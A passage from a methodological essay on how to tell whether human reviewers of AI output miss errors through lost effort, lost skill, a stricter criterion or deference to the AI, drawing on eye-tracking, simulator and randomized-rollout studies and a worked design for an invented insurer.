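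| Later, recognising less | 50 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 53% |

In the middle row, the reviewer catches the same share of the errors they look at as before, so the whole fall comes from looking at fewer errors. In the bottom row, they look at as many errors as before but catch far fewer of them. The eye tracker approximately measures the share inspected (e).

The 600-millisecond limit is less reliable than the rest of the scheme. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at about half a second, and *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* warns that any single limit may misclassify misses, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. If a reviewer needs two seconds to recognise a faint shadow but looks away after one, the scheme classifies the miss as a decision error, even though they never recognised the shadow. Testers should therefore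 give most weight to whether the reviewer looked at the error at all.

The mix of misses also depends on the task. Radiologists read CT scans of the lungs by scrolling through a stack of slices. Some search each slice widely ("scanners"), and others keep their eyes on one region while scrolling quickly ("drillers"). *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that search errors were more common among scanners (60%) than drillers (30%). *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that readers made almost no search errors in a simulated flight through the colon. If a hospital compared misses on last year's X-rays with misses on this year's CT scans, the mix could differ even if its radiologists had not changed.

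### Where people look when an AI marks the image

Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, provide early evidence on endoscopists. They showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, 10 of them novices, who pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Each person watched every video twice, three weeks apart, once with the AI's boxes and once without. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and in the other 12 the AI marked only normal tissue.

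Participants' eyes travelled a median of 233 cm with the AI on and 249 cm without it. In the videos without polyps, the median fell from 369 cm to 330 cm with the AI. Troya and colleagues interpret the shorter distance as less effort, presumably because participants were waiting for a box to appear. But participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, so the experiment gives no sign that they missed more by looking around less. They made more false alarms with the AI, a median of six instead of four. Troya and colleagues warn that people who wait for boxes could miss a polyp that the AI doesn't mark, which is plausible, but their results don't show it.

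Reviewers can look at less of an image and still be more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100. The radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast with the AI and 11.1% without it, but they looked at the cancers for longer with the AI (5.4 seconds against 4.4). Time per case was similar, at 30.8 seconds with the AI and 29.4 without. Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the AI, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

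To a manager who tracked only coverage, these radiologists would have seemed to be slacking, but they had moved their attention to where the AI gave them good reason to look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, who points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it, so they could have trusted it more. That advice depends on the AI staying as good as it was on those 150 cases. Half of them were cancers, compared with fewer than one in a hundred cases at a screening clinic.

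Other displays can have the opposite effect on gaze. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, boxes around suspicious areas led radiologists to take longer and look at more of the lungs. So testers have no standard effect of AI on gaze to compare a department against.

Averages over mostly correct AI advice also hide what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) therefore chose 60 mammograms that included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked. Ten readers in the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the set without AI and again with it six weeks later.

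On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations per second with the AI (0.44 instead of 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Lost skill is a very unlikely explanation, because the readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier.

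The eye movements are weaker evidence of reduced effort than the researchers suggest. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median of 25 seconds for cases where the AI marked nothing, and over that time the difference in fixation rate comes to less than one fixation. One fixation fewer could explain a 32-point drop only if the missing fixation would often have landed on the cancer. The averages don't show whether it would have, but the recordings should make it possible to check whether the reader's eyes reached each missed cancer.

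With the AI, readers also flagged fewer of the normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked. Their specificity on these mammograms, the share they correctly passed as normal, rose from 21% to 39%, whereas simply following the AI should have lowered it. Fewer flags on both kinds of case suggests that readers used a stricter criterion in the second round, either because of the AI or because they had seen the images before. Every reader worked without the AI first, so the results fit either explanation.

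### How much checking an AI deserves

Checking an accurate AI less can be sensible, as the *Queue & AI* model showed. Moray and Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, proposed comparing people with a model of ideal checking. By that standard, someone is *complacent* only if they check the raw information less often than the aid's reliability warrants.

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts letters and a reviewer can open the patient's record to check each one. Opening the record takes two minutes and reveals 90% of errors, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. If a share p of letters contain an error, opening the record saves 0.9 × 60 × p, or 54p, minutes per letter on average, so it is worth the two minutes when p is above about 3.7%.

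| Kind of letter | Letters a week | Share with errors | Ideal number of records opened | Reviewer A opens | Reviewer B opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 70 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Medication | 30 | 8% | 30 | 30 | 5 |

Reviewer A can expect to catch about 2.2 errors a week and Reviewer B about 0.8, but ranking them by records opened would put B first, because B opens 50 and A only 30. B is complacent about medication letters and wastes an hour and a half on appointments.

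The calculation assumes that somebody knows the error rate. If nobody opens the records for appointment letters, nobody will notice when their error rate goes up. The radiologist Paola Clauser raises this problem in an editorial that Hall quotes, warning that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in an AI's performance after a software update. The calculation also ignores the practice reviewers get from checking, so an organisation that wants to keep their skills has to ask for more checks than the ideal rate.

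### What the clicks recorded in a spacecraft simulator

Researchers can measure checking without an eye tracker if people have to click to see each piece of information. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis. The tank levels, gas flows and graphs needed to check the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds.

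For each fault, the researchers listed the gauges needed to verify the diagnosis. A student's score was the share of those gauges they opened before ordering a repair, and the average was 60%. At the 14th fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the 23 students accepted it. On the first nine faults, when the aid was right, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary gauges, compared with 49% for those who later accepted it. A checking score from weeks when the AI makes no mistakes can therefore give early warning of who will miss one, though this evidence comes from only 23 students.

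This score measures whether someone opened enough gauges to verify a diagnosis. It leaves out part of what Moray and Inagaki had in mind, which is whether the diagnosis was worth verifying given how often the aid was right. The students had been warned to cross-check, so opening 49% fell short of their instructions, but whether they should ideally have opened more depends on how serious a wrong repair would be.

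The half of the students who had seen the aid miss two faults during training later opened more gauges while everything seemed normal (19 clicks a minute against 14). When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 18% of them failed to notice, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly, and just as many of them fell for the wrong diagnosis. Seeing one kind of failure restored checks for that kind only. A tester who plants missing warnings and finds that reviewers now look for them shouldn't assume that they are also more careful about wrong claims.

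Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, repeated the test in a revised simulator and separated gauges that were necessary for a check from gauges that were only useful. Over three 40-minute blocks, people with an aid opened fewer of the useful gauges but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They checked less overall, but their checks were just as complete. The equivalent for a code reviewer would be to stop rereading the helper functions that a change doesn't touch.

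### Looking without seeing, and not knowing where to look

When the aid in that simulator gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people using it accepted the diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every gauge they needed to check it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. People who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each gauge than usual, but those who accepted it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that participants checked the gauges without taking in what they showed.

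This weakens the inference from long looks to lost skill. Those 11 people had passed a test on the system, but an eye tracker would have recorded them as looking at everything, and a tester might have concluded that they no longer understood it. After the aid was switched off, the groups that had used one correctly diagnosed about the same share of faults as before they got it, so the 11 people's attention had failed rather than their knowledge.

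In a second experiment with 88 people, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as someone had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which gauges the person had opened and how the values related to each other. People who had opened all the necessary gauges but couldn't report what they showed had looked at the values without taking them in, while those who could report the contradiction but had still followed the aid had deferred to it. A tester can ask reviewers the same questions right after they approve a planted error, but the questions only work once or twice because reviewers soon learn to memorise what they open.

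Research on radiologists also suggests that people who look at something for a long time and still pass over it don't always lack the skill to recognise it. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* describes work in which readers looked at an image a second time, with feedback based on where their eyes had dwelt, and their overall performance improved by 16%. So they could recognise at least some of what they had passed over, although part of the gain may have come just from looking twice.

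Not looking is also weak evidence of lost effort, because knowing where to look is part of the skill. In a study of 18 endoscopists described in *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, those who looked more at the outer parts of the picture tended to find polyps in more patients. A novice who stares at the centre will make many search errors even when trying hard.

AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a later trial in which 18 endoscopists, including experts, found adenomas in 53.3% of patients when a system tracked their eyes and guided them towards the outer segments of the screen, and in 39.2% without it. They took about the same time in both cases (8.4 and 8 minutes). If low effort had been the only problem, a hint about where to look shouldn't have helped this much. But the endoscopists knew when the system was on, and a reminder can also make people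 try harder.

An endoscopist who has used AI for a year may therefore stop looking at the edges of the screen either because they no longer bother or because they have lost the habit of a good search pattern without noticing. Troya and colleagues also worry that trainees who learn with the AI's boxes on may never develop that pattern.

### Logs of files, evidence and tests

Most reviewers of AI output don't work at an eye tracker, but their software can record which files they opened, which sources they expanded and which tests they ran. The spacecraft experiments suggest a way to use these records. For each planted error, the tester lists the smallest set of things a reviewer would have to open or run to find it, then checks which of them the reviewer opened or ran.

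Suppose an AI agent writes code that deletes inactive accounts after 30 days, but company policy is to wait 90. The code looks flawless, so a reviewer can find the error only by knowing the policy or opening it. If a reviewer studies the code for six minutes and approves it, eye-tracking data from the code alone would suggest a decision error. But if the log shows that they never opened the policy, the miss is closer to a search error. They may have skipped the policy to save effort, or they may not have known that deletions need checking against it. Asking them afterwards would usually show which.

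The tester should require only the smallest set of items needed to expose the error, because a longer list penalizes expertise. A senior engineer who knows the policy by heart doesn't need to open it, so the tester should accept any method that would expose the error and choose facts that people don't know from memory. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* could see a line only by looking it up, but people can know a fact without doing so.

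Like response times, logs can't show whether anyone read an open file, and they don't record work done in a separate editor. Tests that start automatically should not count as checks. Even running the right test doesn't prove that a reviewer really checked the output, since some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* misread test output that exposed the defect. Reviewers who know that a score depends on what they open can also open files without reading them. Logs are probably most useful when they don't affect anyone's appraisal.

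A missing click is therefore better evidence than a click. If the log is complete and the reviewer never opened anything that would have exposed the error, they didn't do the check, whatever their skill.

### The same eyes with the AI on and off

The AI's marks draw reviewers' eyes towards some places and away from others, often for good reasons, as the mammography results show. So a gap in coverage between exposed and comparison reviewers while the AI is on could mean only that the exposed reviewers have learned to use the marks well. The tester should also record gaze in a block without the AI, using images as difficult as those in the assisted block. Half of the reviewers should start with the AI and half without.

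If exposed reviewers cover less of the image with the AI on but as much as comparison reviewers with it off, the AI's marks were guiding them and they can still search. If they also cover less with the AI off, they have either carried over a habit or forgotten how to search, and a bonus for accuracy can help to tell which. If, with the AI off, they look at the errors for as long as comparison reviewers do but still miss more of them, neither deference to the AI nor too little looking explains the misses. Lost skill is then much more likely, particularly if they can't report afterwards what was wrong with the image.

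Recording both blocks also helps because the camera, like an observer in the clinic, probably makes people in any gaze study look more carefully than usual. If it makes them equally careful with the AI on and off, the difference between the two blocks is still informative, even though neither block shows their ordinary behavior. Prescription glasses can also make recordings unusable, as they did for four of the 21 participants in the study by Troya and colleagues, three of them experienced. The most senior reviewers, who have the most skill to lose, are the most likely to need reading glasses.

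## Combining the tests in one study

One study can run all of these tests on the same people if it starts before they get the AI. The plan below is for an invented insurer with 240 reviewers, in 24 teams, who check letters to customers before they go out. The insurer is about to give them an AI checker that marks sentences likely to be wrong.

### A year at an invented insurer

Before anyone has the AI, every reviewer checks 40 letters, ten of which contain planted errors. This baseline shows whether the teams start out equally good at finding errors. A year later, it also helps to tell reviewers who have got worse from those who were never good.

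The insurer then gives the AI to the teams in random order, as Gan and Gan propose. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* design, because the share of teams with the tool rises in steps until every team has it. The tester draws lots to sort the teams into four groups of six. Group A gets the AI immediately, group B after four months, group C after eight, and group D only after the main test in month 12. At that test, the groups have therefore used the AI for 12, 8, 4 and 0 months. They all check the same letters in the same week, so neither the season nor the difficulty of the letters can explain a difference between them.

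For the main test, each reviewer checks 40 new letters in a single session. Each reviewer is randomly assigned to work with the AI on or off, and either to get their usual pay or to be told about a bonus a few minutes before starting. Reviewers in group D always work with the AI off, because they have never used it and because Liu and colleagues found lower unaided scores after only ten minutes with an AI. Each reviewer takes the test under one set of conditions, so nobody goes from letters with a bonus to letters without one.

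Sessions with the AI turned on need to include letters that the AI gets wrong. To find them, the tester can first run the AI on a much larger set, then pick planted errors that it left unmarked and some clean letters that it marked. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 20 people searched images with and without a computer aid. Their sensitivity was highest when the aid was right, lower without an aid, and lowest when the aid was wrong.

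Throughout the year, the software logs how long each letter stays open and whether the reviewer opens the customer's file. The log is more useful if the tester knows how many errors a reviewer should catch with a given amount of effort. *Counting the Bandages* worked this out for its AI reviewer by fixing the number of lookups. When the reviewer later made less effort, it missed no more errors than the resulting curve predicted (estimated excess −0.03, interval −0.15 to 0.10).

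The insurer could draw a similar curve at baseline by showing reviewers some letters for fixed lengths of time. If group A's reviewers catch fewer errors a year later in the same amount of time, hurrying can't explain the difference, though poor concentration still could.

After the main test, groups A and D practise on letters for a month without the AI and see the right answers. They then take a final test, with a bonus for everyone. Group D waits another month for the AI.

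### What each cause predicts

The five likely causes of a low catch rate should leave different patterns in group A's results. The table compares them with group D's:

| Cause | Catches with the AI off, usual pay | Catches with the AI off, bonus | False alarms | Logs or eye movements | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort withdrawal | Fewer | As many | Fall in proportion to catches | Less reading, fewer files opened | Little change |
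| Skill loss | Fewer | Still fewer | Same or higher | As much reading, but more errors missed in what they read | Gap narrows over several sessions |
| Both | Fewer | Part of the gap remains | Fall by less than catches | Less reading, and more errors missed in what they read | Remaining gap narrows |
| Stricter criterion | Fewer | More than before, if flagging now pays | Fall by much more than catches | Normal reading; reviewers may be able to describe errors they let pass | Improves once feedback shows the misses |
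| Deference to the AI | As many | As many | With the AI on, follow its marks | With the AI on, they read unmarked errors and approve them | Little change |

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each cell gives the catch rate for errors the AI left unmarked, then the false-alarm rate for clean letters it left unmarked.

| | AI on, usual pay | AI on, bonus | AI off, usual pay | AI off, bonus |
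|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group D (no AI yet) | – | – | 72% / 9% | 80% / 10% |
| Group A, effort withdrawal | 45% / 5.6% | 80% / 10% | 45% / 5.6% | 80% / 10% |
| Group A, skill loss | 45% / 9% | 50% / 10% | 45% / 9% | 50% / 10% |
| Group A, both | 45% / 7.5% | 60% / 10% | 45% / 7.5% | 60% / 10% |
| Group A, stricter criterion | 45% / 1.5% | 66% / 4.4% | 45% / 1.5% | 66% / 4.4% |
| Group A, deference | 45% / 1.5% | 50% / 1.7% | 72% / 9% | 80% / 10% |

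Group D inspects 90% of letters for the usual pay and all of them for the bonus. In the letters it inspects, it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of clean letters. If group A has only withdrawn effort, it is as accurate as group D on the letters it inspects, but it inspects only 56% of them until the bonus is offered. If it has only lost skill, it inspects as many letters as group D but catches only half of the errors in them. If it has lost both, it inspects 75% of letters and catches 60% of the errors in those. If it has adopted a stricter criterion, it can tell errors from correct letters as well as ever but flags fewer, and the bonus moves its cutoff halfway back. Reviewers who defer to the AI use the strict cutoff only when the AI is on. The bonus doesn't change that, because reviewers who think the AI is usually right expect to earn more by agreeing with it.

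In every version of group A, reviewers catch 45% of these errors in ordinary work, so a manager who measured only that rate could not identify the cause. Switching the AI off shows whether the cause is deference. The bonus then separates lost effort, where the catch rate returns to 80%, from lost skill, where it reaches only 50%.

Testers need the false-alarm rate to recognise that group A is using a stricter criterion. Group A's catch rate is 27 points below group D's with the usual pay and 14 points below with the bonus, so the recovery share (the part of the gap that closes when both groups have a strong reason to try) is about half. Group A's catch rate of 66% and false-alarm rate of 4.4% give a d' of 2.12, the same as group D's, so its reviewers have lost no skill. A tester who looked only at catches would attribute half of the gap to lost effort and suspect that lost skill explained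 the rest.

A reviewer might also stop looking for errors when the AI is on but keep looking when it is off, which may be a sensible habit. With the AI off, this reviewer's results would match the deference row. With the AI on, a bonus would raise this reviewer's catch rate to 80% and the log would show more reading, whereas a deferring reviewer would read everything and still miss half of the errors.

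In a real team, half the reviewers may have stopped trying while the other half have forgotten how to find the errors. The team's average would then look like the "both" row even if no reviewer had both problems. To look for this, the tester can check whether the reviewers who read least are also the ones who do better with the bonus.

### Adding up evidence with d'²

Gan and Gan have a way of splitting a test result into what the people know and what the AI adds. It uses the square of d', because squares add up when pieces of evidence are independent. If one clue gives a d' of 1.2 and an unrelated clue gives 1.6, someone who combines them in the best way gets a d' of 2.0, since 1.44 + 2.56 = 4. Therefore

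d'² without the AI = baseline evidence + human capability

d'² with the AI = baseline evidence + human capability + what the AI adds

Baseline evidence is what a person untrained in the task would notice, and the tester can measure it by testing such people. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of correct items catch 50.0% of errors without their automated checker and 91.1% with it. These rates give d' values of 1.645 and 2.993. Their squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If untrained people have a d'² of 0.25, human capability accounts for the other 2.46 of the unaided 2.71. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, the reviewers would need a capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times what they have.

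The tester can also score the checker alone on the same cases. In this illustration the checker's own d'² is 6.25, the same amount it adds to the reviewers' d'². If it adds less than its own d'², Gan and Gan conclude that the people and the checker detect the same things, or that the people don't make full use of the checker, for instance because they defer to it.

If the reviewers just copy the checker's verdicts, their d'² with the checker is 6.25, so the checker adds only 6.25 − 2.71 = 3.54. The shortfall is 2.71, which is everything the reviewers could have contributed themselves. Reviewers who ignore the checker gain nothing from it, so their shortfall is 6.25. Underuse does happen, as when Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the better AI too often.

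The size of the shortfall alone doesn't show whether reviewers are copying the checker or have no knowledge to add to it, because both give the same result. To tell these apart, the tester can ask some reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the checker's. If they found errors alone but approved the same output after the checker passed it, they were deferring. A checker that only reports "pass" or "fail" will also add less than its underlying score would, because the reviewer can't see how close the decision was.

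Gains in d'² also make a fairer comparison between experts and beginners than gains in d'. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an automated aid improved the detection scores of novices but not measurably those of certified screeners. The screeners may still have benefited, because an aid that adds 0.5 to everyone's d'² raises a d' of 1.3 by about 0.18 but a d' of 2.3 by only about 0.11, which a small study can easily miss. The aid also changed how readily both groups flagged bags.

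Gan and Gan's method has no term for effort, so it can count lost effort as lost capability. For example, the reviewer from the first section stopped inspecting 37.5% of items but lost no skill. Their measured d' fell from 2.12 to 1.53, so their d'² fell from about 4.5 to 2.35, which the method would count as a loss of about half their capability. Unaided d'² measures capability only when reviewers are trying, and the tester needs the bonus to find out whether they are.

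### How small a loss the tests can miss

Gan and Gan's standard error of 0.25, for a test with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, falls to about 0.16 with 400 clean cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases because false alarms are rare, and five false alarms in a hundred could easily have been three or eight. Clean cases also take less work to prepare, since nobody has to plant errors in them.

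These standard errors are large for a test of a single person. Comparing two tests, each with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 clean cases, gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop in d' only if the drop is at least about 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a drop of 1 means that a reviewer who used to catch 50% of errors now catches 16%. With 400 clean cases in each test, the reviewer's catch rate would still have to fall to about 25% for the same chance of detection.

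In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers without practice lose 0.37 of their d'² in one period, which lowers the catch rate from 50% to about 45%. Gan and Gan say a single test can't detect this. By the same approximation, detecting it would take about 70 reviewers, each judging 100 + 100 cases before the loss and again after it, or about 30 reviewers with 100 + 400. At two minutes per case, 200 cases take nearly seven hours, so few organisations could test each reviewer this way even once a year.

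The insurer's main test therefore has to pool its reviewers. With the AI off and a bonus on offer, the 15 reviewers in group A judge 150 planted errors and the 30 in group D judge 300. If every judgement were independent, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.46 in d', equivalent to a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 65% with the false-alarm rate at 10%. It would miss a fall to 72% about two times in three. The test is less sensitive than these figures suggest, because one person's judgements tend to be alike, as do the habits of people on the same team.

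When a reviewer makes no false alarms, d' can't be calculated, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment on people who chose between plans with automated advice, used a common fix. It replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of clean cases for the false alarm rate and the number of cases with errors for the hit rate. With this fix, d' depends on the number of cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and makes no false alarms has a d' of 3.42 if there were 100 clean cases and 2.80 if there were 20. Using fewer clean cases after the first year would therefore lower d' even if the reviewer had lost no skill, so every test needs the same number of clean cases.

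Gan and Gan also propose estimating how fast skill fades by testing people repeatedly and relating each score to the previous one, adjusting for recorded practice and training. A coefficient of 0.53 between scores six months apart implies that people keep about 90% of their skill each month, since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. Random error in the scores lowers this coefficient, so skill seems to fade faster than it does. To correct for this, they score two halves of each test separately and use one half to adjust for the error in the other. If effort also fell during those six months, however, the estimate would include that fall as lost skill.

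### What a random rollout can settle

Gan and Gan say that before-and-after comparisons can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, case mix or trends over time. They say "the randomized rollout is designed to do" this.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a trial that gave AI to 42 randomly selected clinics for American veterans and used another 97 as controls. The control clinics were also assigned random dates, so that both groups had a before and an after. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the clinics with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the controls. The estimated effect of the AI is therefore 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2 from a before-and-after comparison without controls. The Polish study had no such controls.

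The claim is too strong about effort. A random rollout accounts for changes in effort that would have happened anyway, such as those from a heavier workload across the whole company, because they affect every group. But the AI itself can make people try less while it wears away their skill. Both changes then appear in group A and not in group D. If group A does worse, the insurer knows that the AI caused it but not whether to pay for training. The experiments by Liu and colleagues, who assigned the AI at random, had this problem. Trattner similarly says that random assignment in his own protocol shows what an AI interface did to later performance but not how.

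Gan and Gan also suggest giving extra training to randomly chosen teams. If the trained teams keep their catch rate while the other teams' rates fall, lost practice is a likely cause of the decline. But monthly training may also raise effort by reminding people that the company cares about errors, so the trained teams need the bonus test too.

Gan and Gan's proposal may not need a bonus, because it calls for controlled assessments rather than measurements of daily work, and professionals may try hard in an assessment anyway, as reactor operators taking a licence exam surely do. This assumption may well hold in some organisations, and the bonus tests it directly. If the bonus was large enough to matter and changes nothing in any group, the unaided scores were a fair measure of skill, and the insurer will have used half of its reviewers to establish this.

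### Practice, observation and people who leave

The tests can hide the loss of skill they are meant to detect, because group A practises unaided work every time it takes a test with the AI off. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the 75 people who never asked the AI for help went from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute, a rise of 90%, in a session that took most people less than an hour. Reviewers with years of experience won't improve that much, but four tests a year might be enough to preserve a skill that would otherwise have faded. The insurer would then wrongly conclude that the AI is harmless.

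Trattner's answer is to count the tests as part of what people experienced and to report the testing schedule with the result. The insurer limits the number of tests by testing each reviewer only once between the baseline and the practice month. It could also leave a random quarter of the reviewers out of the baseline test. If those reviewers do worse than their colleagues in month 12, the baseline test itself taught people something. The tester should withhold the answers until the main test is over.

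People who know they are being tested probably try harder, and this affects the usual-pay sessions most, since they are supposed to show ordinary effort. Group D can't fully correct for this, because reviewers who had been skimming can add much more effort than reviewers who were already reading every letter. A test session may therefore close part of the gap before the tester offers any money, and the bonus will then seem to recover too little. If the logs show that group A's reviewers opened twice as many customer files in the test as they did the week before, the session hasn't measured their ordinary effort. Planting a few errors in ordinary letters, and having the insurer intercept those letters before posting, would give a better measure.

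Over a year, some reviewers quit or change jobs. Suppose that on a team of ten, five people catch 80% of errors and five catch 60%, for an average of 70%. If three of the better reviewers leave because checking the AI bores them, the average drops to about 66%, although nobody has become worse at the work. The tester should compare each person with their own baseline and ask people to take the test before they leave. A reviewer who moves from a team in group A to one in group D should still count in group A, because they bring their habits with them. Gan and Gan treat departures as a loss of capability. This is reasonable for an organisation that wants to know whether it can still catch errors, but that measure doesn't show what happened to the people who stayed.

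Colleagues also copy each other. Reviewers in group D may hear that nobody else reads the attachments, or may paste letters into a chatbot at home. This narrows the gap between the groups and makes the AI seem less harmful than it is. Trattner's calculation assumes that one person's practice doesn't affect another's results. Gan and Gan suggest randomly assigning clusters of teams rather than single teams, so that people who work closely together get the AI at the same time.

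Larger clusters make the study less precise, however. To estimate how many unrelated people would provide the same information, statisticians divide the number of people in the study by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the insurer's 240 reviewers provide about as much information as 126 unrelated people. If the insurer drew lots for clusters of 30 and ρ stayed the same, the divisor would be 3.9 and the 240 reviewers would provide about as much information as 62 unrelated people.

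The supplier may also update the AI during the year. Group A would then have a year's experience with one version and take the test with another. The insurer can keep the old version running for the study, or score the AI on its own at each test date to at least measure how much it has changed.

### The nearest published studies

No published study in this literature has all the parts of this design. The nearest ones compare as follows:

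| | Baseline before the AI | AI assigned to some people at random | Test without the AI | Tested a professional skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American veterans' clinics | Yes | Yes, by facility | No | Yes |
| Polish clinics | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norwegian clinics | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese hospital | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
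| Puzzles with costly AI help | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these experiments varied the incentive. In the puzzle experiment, everyone could earn a bonus for correct answers, which helps to rule out low effort, but there was no group without a bonus for comparison. Other experiments, such as the one with mazes, did vary the pay of people with an AI adviser, but only within a single session, which was too short for anyone to lose a skill.

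The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), has the longest exposure, three years, and found no decline without the AI. A single centre installed the AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. This gives AI-on and AI-off results from the same months, which is half of the insurer's main test. But the centre's doctors probably kept doing a good deal of unaided work, which would have preserved their skill, so an organisation that switches the AI on in every room can't expect the same result. The analysis also left out 13,245 of the 18,962 patients before matching the rest.

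Random assignment with a delayed test is more common in studies of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people. Having an AI assistant raised participants' scores on a supervised test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, although participants chose for themselves how to use it. A design like the insurer's should therefore be able to detect an improvement as well as a loss.

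The study by Dominitz and colleagues comes closest to what an organisation would need. It included 816 endoscopists, used random assignment and recorded withdrawal time as a measure of effort. The AI made no detectable difference to withdrawal time. But the facilities with the AI had it available throughout the later period, so the study can't show how their doctors would have performed without it. The researchers say the effect on skill remains undetermined.

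They could have found out by switching the AI off on a random tenth of days. That would have given about 3,500 unaided colonoscopies, enough to measure the detection rate to within about two points, or a somewhat wider margin after allowing for differences between facilities. On half of those days, the facility could have told doctors that a colleague would review their recordings, which would have shown how much of any fall in detection was due to lost effort. But if the AI adds 4.9 points, doctors would have found adenomas in about 170 fewer patients on the days without it. A test on recorded videos would avoid that harm.
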